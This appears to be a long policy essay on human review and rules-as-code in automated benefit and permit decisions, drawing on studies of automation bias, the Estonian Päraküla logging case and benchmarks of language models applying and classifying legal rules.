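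Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be rearrested. Nobody can look up the answer, and statistical models usually predict better than people, so it's unsurprising that people make bad corrections. The shop assistant's pay is different because one phone call could settle it, which should make good review easier. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have found automation bias mostly in tasks with a knowable answer, such as flying a plane or diagnosing an illness, and reluctance to use algorithms mostly in forecasting. A benefits office may therefore have reviewers who could find the right answer but don't look for it.

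### When review adds more errors than it removes

Let *e* be the share of the software's proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *f* the share of correct proposals that reviewers wrongly change. After review,

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose 3% of proposals are wrong, and reviewers catch 30% of these but wrongly change 1% of the correct ones. They miss errors in 2.1% of all decisions (0.03 × 0.7) and introduce errors in another 0.97% (0.97 × 0.01). The final error rate is 3.07%, slightly higher than the 3% without review. In an office with a million claims a year, reviewers would correct 9,000 wrong decisions but make 9,700 correct ones wrong, a net increase of 700 errors. At two minutes per claim, this sign-off would require 22 full-time officials.

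Review reduces errors only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, so that *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*. Rearranging gives

*e* > *f* / (*c* + *f*)

With *c* at 30% and *f* at 1%, review helps only if the software is wrong in more than 3.2% of cases. Equivalently, more than half of the reviewers' changes must be right. In the example, 9,000 of the 18,700 changes (48%) were right.

Better software therefore makes review harder to justify. If only 1% of proposals are wrong and reviewers still catch 30% of them, they can afford to spoil no more than about 0.3% of the correct ones. The same arithmetic applies to decision classes. Here are the unchanged renewals and first refusals from the earlier example of an office making 10,000 decisions a week, assuming the same reviewers:

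| Decisions reviewed | Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| First refusals | 5% | 4.45% |
| Unchanged renewals | 0.1% | 1.07% |

Review makes the refusals slightly better and the renewals ten times worse. The result for renewals is probably too pessimistic, since officials have little reason to change a routine renewal. But for review to improve renewals, officials would have to wrongly change fewer than about one correct renewal in 3,300.

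Some errors do more harm than others, which a simple count ignores. When officials review only refusals, missing an error leaves an eligible person without money, while wrongly overturning a refusal pays someone who doesn't qualify. If the first does harm *M* and the second harm *F*, review reduces total harm if *ecM* > (1 − *e*)*fF*. At an error rate of 3%, an agency that considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful payment should keep the reviewers, even though they slightly increase the number of errors. This comparison leaves out what the reviewers cost.

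### How many errors reviewers catch

A catch rate of 30% is similar to those found in experiments with planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites work by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, and were about as likely to miss an omission as a false statement.

Reviewers miss small errors more often than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately changed some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. Similarly, a caseworker would probably notice a monthly income of 15,100 euros, but an incorrect entry of 1,510 euros would look ordinary for someone who works in a shop.

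Reviewers may also not know how many errors they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced work with a hidden defect. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. An agency that asks its caseworkers whether sign-off is working may therefore get a reassuring answer even when they are missing errors.

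The rate of wrong changes is harder to estimate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect advice from a decision aid in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. These rates are shares of all trials, so they can't be used directly in the formula, but they suggest 1% may be an optimistic guess for *f*. The cadets showed less automation bias than the public but were not similarly better at following correct advice.

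These experiments tested doctors, programmers and soldiers, mostly on artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises oversight research for relying on controlled checking exercises, which it says reveal little about what overseers do at work. Nobody seems to have measured *c* and *f* for caseworkers who sign off benefit decisions, so an agency should treat any figure from a hospital study as a rough guess.

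### Reviewers who override often and still let bias through

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals would stop a discriminatory AI. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to "hire" or "lend to" these people, choosing one from each of 12 pairs. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had performed.

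Of the professionals, 460 decided alone and 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, but didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice. The advice still changed who got chosen. Participants working alone favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men.

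Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants often disagreed with the software, but this didn't stop its bias, which is the more worrying result for a public body. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the software.

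Experiments closer to government also suggest that people follow algorithmic advice selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed those that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. In two other experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They showed no automation bias overall, but were more likely to accept a low prediction if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

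So the caseworker may well reject some proposals, but he is unlikely to reject the proposal to refuse the shop assistant if he already suspects that shop workers under-report their earnings.

### The screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from call screeners in Allegheny County, which began using its risk tool in August 2016. Faulty database queries then produced wrong inputs for some of the scores, often zeros in place of information the county held. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen.

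Cases with similar displayed scores had different outcomes, so the screeners were not following the tool blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30% otherwise. The investigations largely supported these decisions. Social workers accepted for services more than half of the families whose risk had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

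The screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all "mandatory" cases for investigation, and 57% of those that had received the label by mistake. They overrode mistaken labels more often, which required a supervisor's approval, but still followed most of them. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear pattern for overestimates. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have calculated. Most were close to the correct score, which could itself be a poor guide to a child's safety.

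Still, these were trained public employees making real decisions, which most experiments lack. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners succeeded. They had listened to the call and could open the county's records themselves, so they could see the facts despite the faulty query. They had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. The tool also gave them only a number, without a persuasive summary that might have discouraged them from looking further.

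Benefits offices could copy the first of these conditions, but the second will disappear as experienced staff retire. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's launch would do as well, but they can't tell from their data. The decisions date from 2016 and 2017, and a fluent case summary written by a language model gives its reader much more to rely on than a number does.

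More recent evidence shows that AI can sometimes make reviewers faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined California debt cases that creditors had won by default. An audit of 188 found that 32% had defects requiring amendment, and 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The researchers built an assistant that gives recommendations with citations to passages in the case file. In a simulated court, it raised reviewers' average accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time by more than 25%.

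This fits the model, because with defects in a third of cases, even a mediocre reviewer does more good than harm. The citations also make checking quick, because the reviewer can go straight to the relevant page. They would have helped the shop assistant only if they had pointed to her form as well as the tax data, since a citation to the 1,510 alone would have been accurate without revealing the error.

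### Monitoring overrides

Agencies usually start with the override rate when they want to know whether reviewers are checking carefully, but the rate alone can't show this. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. In Allegheny County, screeners overrode 34% of mandatory labels. The difference may only mean that the Spanish system was right more often. In a Polish employment office where the manager had prohibited changes, a rate near zero would have shown only that staff obeyed the manager.

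Three groups of reviewers can have the same override rate but very different results. In this table, the software is wrong in 3% of cases and every group overrides 1.87% of proposals.

| Reviewers | Errors caught | Correct proposals spoiled | Overrides that are right | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 0.07% | 96% | 1.27% |
| As in the earlier example | 30% | 1% | 48% | 3.07% |
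| Overriding at random | 1.87% | 1.87% | 3% | 4.76% |

The fourth column is the most useful, and an agency can estimate it by having someone fully re-examine a sample of overrides. Re-examining 200 overrides at 45 minutes each takes 150 hours, a tenth of one official's working year, and gives an estimate accurate to about seven percentage points. If clearly fewer than half of the overrides are right, sign-off adds more errors than it removes.

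A minimum override rate would be a mistake. Some guidance Green reviews implies that officials who nearly always agree with the software aren't really deciding. But if managers told the middle group to override 5% of proposals, and all the extra overrides were of correct proposals, the final error rate would double to 6.2%.

### Planted errors

Sampling overrides doesn't reveal the errors reviewers missed. To test for those, an agency can plant cases with known mistakes. Luggage screening already uses a similar method called Threat Image Projection, in which the machine occasionally inserts a fictional weapon into an X-ray image and then shows the screener whether they spotted it. The EDPS recommends this method for automated decisions because reviewers' attention drifts when real errors are rare.

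A caseworker who signs off a claim every two minutes handles about 45,000 a year. If the office plants a deliberate error in one of every 200 claims, it gets 225 tests a year, enough to estimate the caseworker's catch rate to within about six percentage points. The planted claims add only 0.5% to the workload. The office would need to make sure that no letter or payment goes out on a planted claim. It would also need to tell staff that some claims are planted, or it may lose their trust.

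The result depends largely on which errors are planted. The teaching-video experiment suggests that large errors would make reviewers seem better at catching mistakes than they are. It would be better to copy mistakes that auditors or tribunals have found in real cases, including plausible ones like the duplicate pay filing. Feedback might also improve reviewers' performance, but the EDPS gives no figures for casework, so for now planted errors are better established as a way to measure review than to improve it.

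### Written reasons and second opinions

*Computer Says No* (2021) summarises research showing that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and take in more information. This is a good argument for making officials write down their reasons. Agencies often ask for reasons only when an official overrides the software, which discourages careful review because agreeing takes less work. An office could also require a short reason in a random 2% of the cases where the official agrees. At five minutes each, that would take about one extra official for a million claims. The reason should name a fact the official checked, since an official can write "I agree with the assessment" without checking anything.

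Having a second official approve each override could correct some mistakes, but it could also discourage caseworkers from overriding. Suppose the second official fully examines all 18,700 overrides in the example and judges 90% of them correctly. The final error rate falls from 3.07% to 2.29%, for the work of about nine officials. That is a good use of their time if caseworkers keep catching errors at the same rate. But the second examination makes rejecting a proposal more work than approving it. If that puts caseworkers off, the catch rate will fall and the gain may vanish. Green lists both written justifications and supervisor approval among the measures that still need testing.

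Having two officials check everything would be worse. If they work independently and either can change the outcome, they catch 51% of errors but also turn almost 2% of correct proposals into errors, and the final error rate rises to 3.4%. In practice, they would also tend to miss the same errors because they would be looking at the same screen.

### Better screens, and deciding first

Redesigning the interface has had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. The researchers designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy barely changed. The time saved would be useful to an agency, but the extra confidence may be harmful if it leads officials to stop checking sooner.

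Explanations can make reviewers' decisions worse. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong recommendations came with simple explanations. It still recommends explanations, and cites other research in which they reduced over-reliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had an incentive to get it right. An agency would have to test whether its own explanations help.

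Requiring officials to form a preliminary view before they see the software's proposal looks more promising, and Green cites experiments in which this improved results. Spatola reports from his own research that tools that gave direct answers made people more reliant on them over time, and then worse at noticing even obvious errors. But to form a view of the shop assistant's claim, the caseworker has to read the file, which takes much of the 45 minutes that sign-off was meant to save.

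Another option is to let the official decide and have software look for mistakes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. After a caseworker makes a preliminary decision, a language model compares it with the documents and the state's written instructions, and flags discrepancies for a reviewer. The simulation allows five minutes per flag and assumes that reviewers may fail to correct some errors the model rightly flags. Since the reviewer knows where to look, a catch rate well above 30% for flagged errors is plausible, but a simulation can't establish it. The state must also keep paying people to make every decision.

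### Where the time comes from

Most of these repairs need time, which many agencies lack, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that time pressure increases over-reliance on software. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was talking about AI agents in general, not about decisions on benefits, and he wanted agents to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. But the pressure he described is widespread. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) notes that American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government was cutting its expert workforce.

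An agency can free some of the time by dropping sign-off where it does least good. If one claim in ten is a first refusal, the 22 officials who would spend two minutes on every claim could spend 20 minutes on each refusal. The model's results suggest that officials should not review renewals anyway, except in random audits that would show whether the error rate had risen. Managers would have to make sure their own targets allow 20 minutes per refusal, or the reviews will shrink back towards two. With 20 minutes, the caseworker could open the shop assistant's form, see the 900 euros and ring her employer.

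## Rules that cannot be fully written as code

Suppose the caseworker calls the employer, learns that the shop assistant earned 900 euros in March, and corrects the record. The office could still wrongly refuse her claim. A friend stays with her three nights a week, and the program requires a yes or no on whether he is a "partner" whose wages count. If a programmer defined that word badly, she will lose her money even though every figure on the caseworker's screen is right.

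### Turning a rule into a program

Suppose the income support law consists of two sentences:

> A person qualifies for income support in any month when the household's income is below 1,400 euros, unless its savings exceed 10,000 euros. The household includes a partner who lives with the claimant.

A programmer might turn this into something like:

```
household = claimant
if lives_with_partner: add partner to household
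income    = household's pay for the month
savings   = household's savings
qualifies = income < 1400 and savings <= 10000
```

The last line comes straight from the law. "Below" means that exactly 1,400 euros is too much, and "exceed" means that exactly 10,000 is fine, so any two competent programmers should write the same thing. The other lines involve choices. "Pay for March" could mean pay for work done in March or money that arrived in March. Savings change daily, so the programmer has to pick a date. Caseworkers face the same gaps, but they can deal with each one when it comes up, while the programmer has to fill them all before the first claim arrives.

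The hardest choice is `lives_with_partner`. Suppose the friend earns 1,600 euros a month and pays part of the rent.

| Programmer's test for a live-in partner | Does the friend count? | Household income | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered at the same address | No | €900 | Grant |
| Stays at least four nights a week | No | €900 | Grant |
| Stays overnight every week | Yes | €2,500 | Refuse |
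| Shares the rent | Yes | €2,500 | Refuse |

All four tests are easy to compute, but none of them directly measures whether the two people are a couple. Programmers tend to use addresses and payments because those are what the records contain. The test the programmer picks will apply to every claimant in the country, although no legislator voted for it.

Even numerical rules leave choices open. A speed limit, for example, doesn't specify whether a driver who stays above it for a minute has committed one offence or many. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Shay and colleagues gave programmers the same record of a car's speed during a real commute and asked each to write a program that issued speeding tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit.

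*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes how programmers working on Colorado's benefits system encoded rules that departed from the law, which led the system to wrongly refuse or cut people's benefits. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer, based on income and asset limits that the law didn't authorise.

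There is still a good case for writing rules as code, because code treats identical claims identically and an agency can correct a bad definition for everyone at once. The idea is also older than today's AI. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) notes that researchers turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program in 1986, and that New Zealand, France and Germany have backed rules-as-code programmes since 2020. Some advocates want governments to write the code while they draft the law, so that legislators would have to decide openly what a term like "partner" means instead of leaving it to a programmer later.

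### Four obstacles

"Partner" is an open-textured legal term, meaning that applying it takes judgment. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers a car but may or may not cover a bicycle. Legislators can replace such a word with a precise test, but the test will give wrong results in situations they didn't foresee, which is often why they chose the vague word.

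Discretion is a different problem. Suppose the law adds that the office "may waive the savings limit to prevent hardship". Two officials could agree on the facts and on what hardship means, and one could still lawfully waive the limit while the other kept it. A programmer could write "waive if savings are under 12,000 euros and there are children", but the office would then be applying a fixed policy instead of weighing each case. Agencies give caseworkers similar guidelines, but a caseworker can depart from them when someone's situation is unusual.

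With nested exceptions, the law does give one right answer, but it is easy to get wrong. Simpson and colleagues invented a statute on spacecraft crews to test this. Crew members need "flight readiness", which means 500 flight hours and a licence (*A*). People aged 60 or over are exempt (*B*), unless the mission is orbital (*C*). Anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless (*D*). A crew member therefore meets the requirement if

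*A* or *D* or (*B* and not *C*)

A programmer who misplaces a bracket might write "*A* or (*B* and (not *C* or *D*))", which exempts experienced pilots only if they are at least 60. The two formulas give different results in two of the 16 combinations, both involving pilots under 60 with 1,000 hours and no licence, so a tester who tried only older pilots would miss the error.

Rules can also conflict or change. A man named Tammer tried to renew his weapons permit through the Estonian police's online portal, but he was still waiting for an appointment to get the psychiatrist's certificate he needed. The portal wouldn't accept an incomplete application. Estonia's Administrative Procedure Act, however, requires authorities to accept incomplete applications and set a deadline for the missing documents. The Supreme Court excused his late application, according to Pilving, in *Requirements for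 electronic procedures in the recent case law*. The portal enforced the rule about certificates but had no way to follow the general rule about procedure. (The majority didn't find the portal's design itself unlawful, though a dissenting opinion held that such portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them.)

Changes in the law cause similar trouble. If the income limit rises to 1,450 euros on 1 July, a program that decides a June claim in July has to use the old limit. A tribunal ruling on the meaning of "partner" may require new code immediately.

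More careful engineering helps with exceptions and changes of date, since a computer can try every combination of conditions. But someone with legal authority has to decide what "partner" means and when to show mercy.

### Checks that share the mistake

Suppose the programmer chose "stays overnight every week" as the test, but a tribunal would count only someone who had moved in. If this difference affects 1% of a million annual claims, the office will wrongly refuse 10,000 people a year.

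An automatic check that uses the same definition will pass all 10,000 refusals, and so will an official who sees only a household income of 2,500 euros and a limit of 1,400. A 2% audit will include about 200 of the affected claims, but auditors who use the office's own definition will pass those too. The office could then report an error rate near zero. A bigger sample won't help, because the auditors would apply the same wrong test to every claim. They need to work from the statute and tribunal decisions, not from the program or a manual based on it.

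An agency could also have a separate team encode the law again and compare the two programs on real claims. Where the results differ, either one team made a mistake or the law allows both readings. But if both teams learned the rules from the same manual, they may well misread the law in the same way.

Language models could make a second encoding much cheaper. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, used a language model to encode the rules of CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, from the published regulations. From the state's appeal decisions, they then extracted the reasons the agency had given each person in 50 disputed cases. They compared those reasons with the encoded rules using a solver, software that tests whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. They report that the solver found legal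 violations in explanations that looked reasonable to human readers.

This approach has the advantage that the second encoding doesn't come from the agency's program. But the language model may misread the law, and the solver will then apply the misreading. A contradiction shows only that the letter fails to justify the refusal, and the person may still be ineligible on other grounds.

### Estonia's automatic logging permits

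In Estonia, a forest owner who wants to fell trees files a forest notification and may start work once the Environmental Board registers it. The Board had automated registration with a fixed-rule program. Pilving, a Supreme Court judge, notes that the Board issued tens of thousands of these permits a year, and that the program could issue one within seconds of receiving an application.

In May 2021 the Board registered ten notifications for 8.5 hectares of forest, including 4.4 hectares of clear-cutting, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Päraküla selts MTÜ vs. Environmental Board*. ERR News' *Estonia's top court* reports four permits, all for clear-cutting. The land was in a core area of the "green network", natural and semi-natural areas planned to preserve ecosystems and offset the effects of settlement and business. The local environmental association Päraküla selts argued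 that 20 endangered bird species lived there and that the Board hadn't considered how felling would affect the network.

The law required the Board to check whether the felling would leave the network intact and working. Pilving explains that the Board had broad discretion because the local plan set no adequate conditions for this area. But nobody had programmed the network's requirements into the system, so the permits were granted without this check.

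Two levels of courts saw no problem with this. Tallinn Administrative Court dismissed the association's complaints in November and December 2021, and the Circuit Court dismissed them on similar grounds. *Raielubade andmise vaidlused kohtupraktikas 2024. aastal* (Vaarmari and Palts, 2024), a review of case law commissioned by a forest-protection group, reports that in another green-network case the Administrative Court reasoned in 2022 that the plans contained no specific ban on felling. These judges seem to have read the law much as the program applied it, so an auditor who followed their reading would probably have passed the permits too.

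The Supreme Court declared the permits unlawful on 28 September 2023, more than two years after they were issued. An authority that uses an information system is responsible for the lawfulness of its decisions, according to the court's summary in *Riigikohtu praktika ülevaade* (2023). The authority must ensure that the system's data are correct, complete and current, and that the system follows every applicable legal rule. ERR News reports that if the available technology can't do this, a person has to take part in the decision. As Pilving summarises the result, agencies may automate standard discretionary decisions, but an official must decide complex or atypical ones.

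The court required the Board to tell the public about a notification before registering it if felling might threaten the green network, and suggested allowing a week or ten days for objections. For those permits, the ruling removes most of the time saved by deciding in seconds. The court didn't ban automatic permits or stop felling in the network, and it rejected the argument that the Board had to assess each permit's climate impact. The Board had to pay 19,000 euros in costs.

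The lower courts then changed their approach. In February 2024 the Circuit Court overturned the Administrative Court's decision in the other green-network case, relying mainly on the Päraküla ruling. In June, Vaarmari and Palts report, the Supreme Court added that administrative costs don't excuse an agency from giving reasons. It also rejected the government's view that a new ten-day wait between permit and felling satisfied the duty to involve other people, because the law requires the Board to hear them before it decides. But in November the Circuit Court upheld a permit for small-scale sanitary felling because such felling couldn't endanger the environment.

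The mistake came to light because an association had the right to sue and kept going after losing twice. Appeals like this depend on outsiders finding out about permits in time. In a ruling on another forest, Riigikohus (2022) said that if the state wanted earlier challenges, it should make permit information easier for environmental groups to get. The court has also dealt with the gap in the plans themselves, ordering the municipal council of Kose in December 2024 to decide again whether its plan should restrict felling to protect the green network (Riigikohus, 2024). If councils set such limits in their plans, programmers will have definite rules to encode.

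### Language models and chains of exceptions

A language model can read the statute, so an agency might skip the programming and ask the model who qualifies. Simpson and colleagues tested this on nested exceptions like those in the spacecraft statute. Their paper comes from Aethis, a company developing its own rules engine, and compares language models with that engine. In the Aethis system, a language model drafts formal rules from legal texts, and a solver then applies them to each case.

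The benchmark has 225 scenarios in four areas: two requirements for British citizenship (56 and 43 scenarios), the invented spacecraft statute (68), and a construction insurance policy with five successive levels of exceptions (58). Each model got the full text and a structured list of facts, and had to answer whether the person or claim was eligible. The researchers usually asked three times and took the majority answer. The frontier models they tried on the citizenship requirements scored 100% there. The nested exceptions were harder:

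| System | Spacecraft, March 2026 | Spacecraft, April 2026 | Insurance, March 2026 | Insurance, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | not retested | 96.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 100% | not tested | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 98.5% | not tested | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.2% | 88.2% | not tested | 97.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.0% | not retested | not tested | not tested |
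| GPT-4.1-mini | not tested | not tested | 79.3% | 87.8% |
| Aethis engine | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(The April insurance test added 16 scenarios.)

In March, every error in these tests was a wrongful refusal. Several models treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it applied only to older ones, just as the program with the misplaced bracket would. When retested ten times on each of the seven spacecraft scenarios it had failed, Claude Opus 4.6 got all 70 answers wrong. An agency that escalates a case only when a model's repeated answers disagree would have caught none of these errors. Telling the model to consider exemptions separately cut wrongful refusals from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals, and accuracy fell to 64.7%.

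By April, the best models had solved nearly everything, so the researchers wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right at low reasoning effort and 19 on its default setting, where it didn't reason at length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 19 and Claude Opus 4.7 got 18. In all three imperfect results, the model wrongly approved a claim that fell into a gap in the cover. The researchers also withdrew an earlier finding that low reasoning effort made GPT-5.4 much worse, because they couldn't reproduce it.

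The engine's 100% is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures agreement with rules that the researchers wrote and loaded into the engine. It shows that the solver applies the rules it is given, but Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the engine can't guarantee that those rules match the law. If the Colorado programmers had used the same engine, it would have applied their mistaken Medicaid rule exactly as written. One of the researchers, who isn't a lawyer, wrote the insurance scenarios, and no insurance professional has validated them. An immigration solicitor wrote the citizenship scenarios.

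Stronger models have come out since April, and some may follow such chains without error. But accuracy also changed while the models' names stayed the same, which is a more lasting problem for a public body. Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nine percentage points on the spacecraft scenarios in a month, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost three, although a change that small could be chance. An agency that had tested its system in March might not know it was running something different in April. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-5.3 between the two rounds, so an agency that had used it couldn't have rerun a March decision, even with the version number logged. A fixed program changes only when the agency changes it, which is a good reason to use language models to help draft rules and ordinary code to apply them.

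### Encoding the clear part and sending the rest to people

Agencies can still automate the part of the law that gives definite answers and have officials decide the rest. In the income support example, the program could decide claims from people who live alone and send officials any that might involve a partner. If officials receive one in ten of a million claims, examining them fully takes 50 officials instead of the 500 needed for all the claims.

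Estonia already works this way in several areas. *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (Pilving and Mikiver, 2020) describes software that uses set criteria to check whether it can approve a tax refund itself or an official must decide. According to *Estonia* (Nyman-Metcalf, 2026), the country's unemployment insurance fund has granted benefits automatically since October 2019 and refused them automatically since February 2023. A planned reform of administrative procedure would add general rules for automated decisions.

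A court also accepted this argument for logging permits. In December 2022, nine months before the Päraküla ruling, Tallinn Administrative Court heard claims that the Environmental Board couldn't lawfully automate decisions involving discretion. The Board replied that it used clear criteria set by officials, who controlled the results. Nyman-Metcalf reports that the court found enough protection for applicants and others because, if a case's parameters were unclear, it could move to a full procedure with a person involved.

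The Päraküla permits show how this safeguard can fail. A case goes to an official only if something marks it as unclear, and the program had no rule that marked these. The fix would have been simple, but someone first had to realise that the green network mattered. A map shows whether a forest is in the network, so one line of code could have sent every such notification to an official, even though the Board couldn't encode what the network needed.

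Legislation doesn't necessarily specify which decisions can be automated either. Estonia's Code of Civil Procedure allows automatic payment orders if software can verify that the conditions for the order are met. This principle is sensible, but someone else still has to work out which conditions software can verify.

### Can a language model draw the line?

An agency might give that job to a language model, especially if an AI agent has to follow thousands of rules. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether models can do it. Rhodes collected 832 separate conditions, including some from the EU's AI Act, guidance from the American financial regulator FINRA, and the rules for a working credit agent. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 labelled each condition as something a fixed check could settle, such as "keep logs for 24 months", or something that needed judgment,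 such as "the disclosure is adequate".

Rhodes measured agreement between pairs of models with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two models agree on 80% of conditions and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6. It was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear-cut examples but 0.20 to 0.50 on the regulatory texts, where at least one model disagreed with the others on 65% of the conditions from the AI Act and 52% of those from FINRA.

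The models also erred in different directions. This table gives their error rates, some calculated from the precision and coverage figures Rhodes reports.

| Model | Regulatory texts: judgment conditions labelled checkable | Regulatory texts: checkable conditions labelled judgment | Credit agent's rules: judgment conditions labelled checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
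| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 | 37% | 24% | 46% |

Labelling a judgment condition as checkable is the more dangerous error, because software then decides something it can't assess and nobody escalates it. The opposite error wastes officials' time. Suppose these rates held for whole claims, which nobody has tested, and 100,000 out of a million claims needed judgment. An office using Llama's labels would automate 37,000 of those by mistake. With Claude Opus's labels, it would automate about 6,000 by mistake but send 486,000 simple claims to officials, enough work for about 240 of them.

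An agency can't simply pick the most cautious model, because GPT-4o was the most cautious on regulatory texts and the least cautious on the credit agent's rules. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look mechanical because they name data fields, such as one for customer consent. That field is easy to read, but if the agent fills it in, checking it shows only that the agent recorded consent.

In regulatory texts, 97% of the conditions that all four models called checkable really were, but requiring unanimity found only a fifth of the checkable conditions. On the agent's rules, where the models made the same mistakes, seven of the 41 unanimous choices were wrong. More detailed instructions led the models to agree on 71 regulatory conditions that had previously divided them, but the agreed answer was right only 57.7% of the time. Labelling all 71 as checkable would have been right 74.6% of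 the time.

As a remedy, Rhodes proposes writing the check that a condition implies and testing how it behaves. The check must use only data the agent can't alter, respond when those data change, and give the same result when someone rewords the record. On the agent's rules, this test rejected five of the seven conditions that all four models had wrongly called checkable, but only 85% of the conditions it accepted were checkable.

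These results come from models much older than those in *Confidently Wrong*, and a language model supplied the "correct" labels for the regulatory texts. When one person labelled 53 FINRA rules independently, the models again disagreed, with κ between 0.34 and 0.48, but all of them erred towards caution. The figures for the agent's rules rest on only 24 judgment conditions. A small reasoning model that Rhodes added later wrongly classified 92% of these conditions as checkable, but its result is weak evidence about the best current models.

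The findings also matter less to a benefits office than to an agent that must apply new rules every day. The office has one law with perhaps a few hundred conditions, so its lawyers can sort the conditions before launch. The lawyers will sometimes disagree, as Estonia's courts did, but they can record the disagreement and send the affected claims to people.

Labelling each condition won't be enough, however, because the same condition can be easy to apply to one claimant and hard to apply to another. Deciding whether someone "lives with a partner" takes no judgment if they live alone, but it does for the shop assistant. The lawyers therefore also have to specify which facts make a claim simple. The safer default is to send a claim to an official unless those facts are present, so that a situation nobody thought of takes up the office's time without costing the claimant money. Even this default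 will protect the shop assistant only if the friend appears somewhere in her record.

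## Cases where the record leaves out what matters

A decision can follow correctly from the record, under a correctly written rule, and still be wrong because the record lacks something. For example, an income support form asks whether the claimant lives with a partner and allows only yes or no. If a shop assistant whose friend stays three nights a week ticks "no", her file won't mention him. Her answer may well be right, but the office can't judge that without knowing about him.

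### Five faults in a record

Records fail in different ways, and each way needs its own repair.

| Fault | In the shop assistant's file | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Her March payslip never reached the office | A list of what a complete file contains |
| Wrong | Her employer's duplicate filing puts her March pay at €1,510 | A second source, such as the employer |
| Out of date | Her contract still shows the hours she worked in February | A date on every fact |
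| Collected for another purpose | The tax data show when her employer reported the pay, not when she earned it | Someone who knows why the data exist |
| Impossible to record | The form has no box for a friend who stays three nights | A conversation with her |

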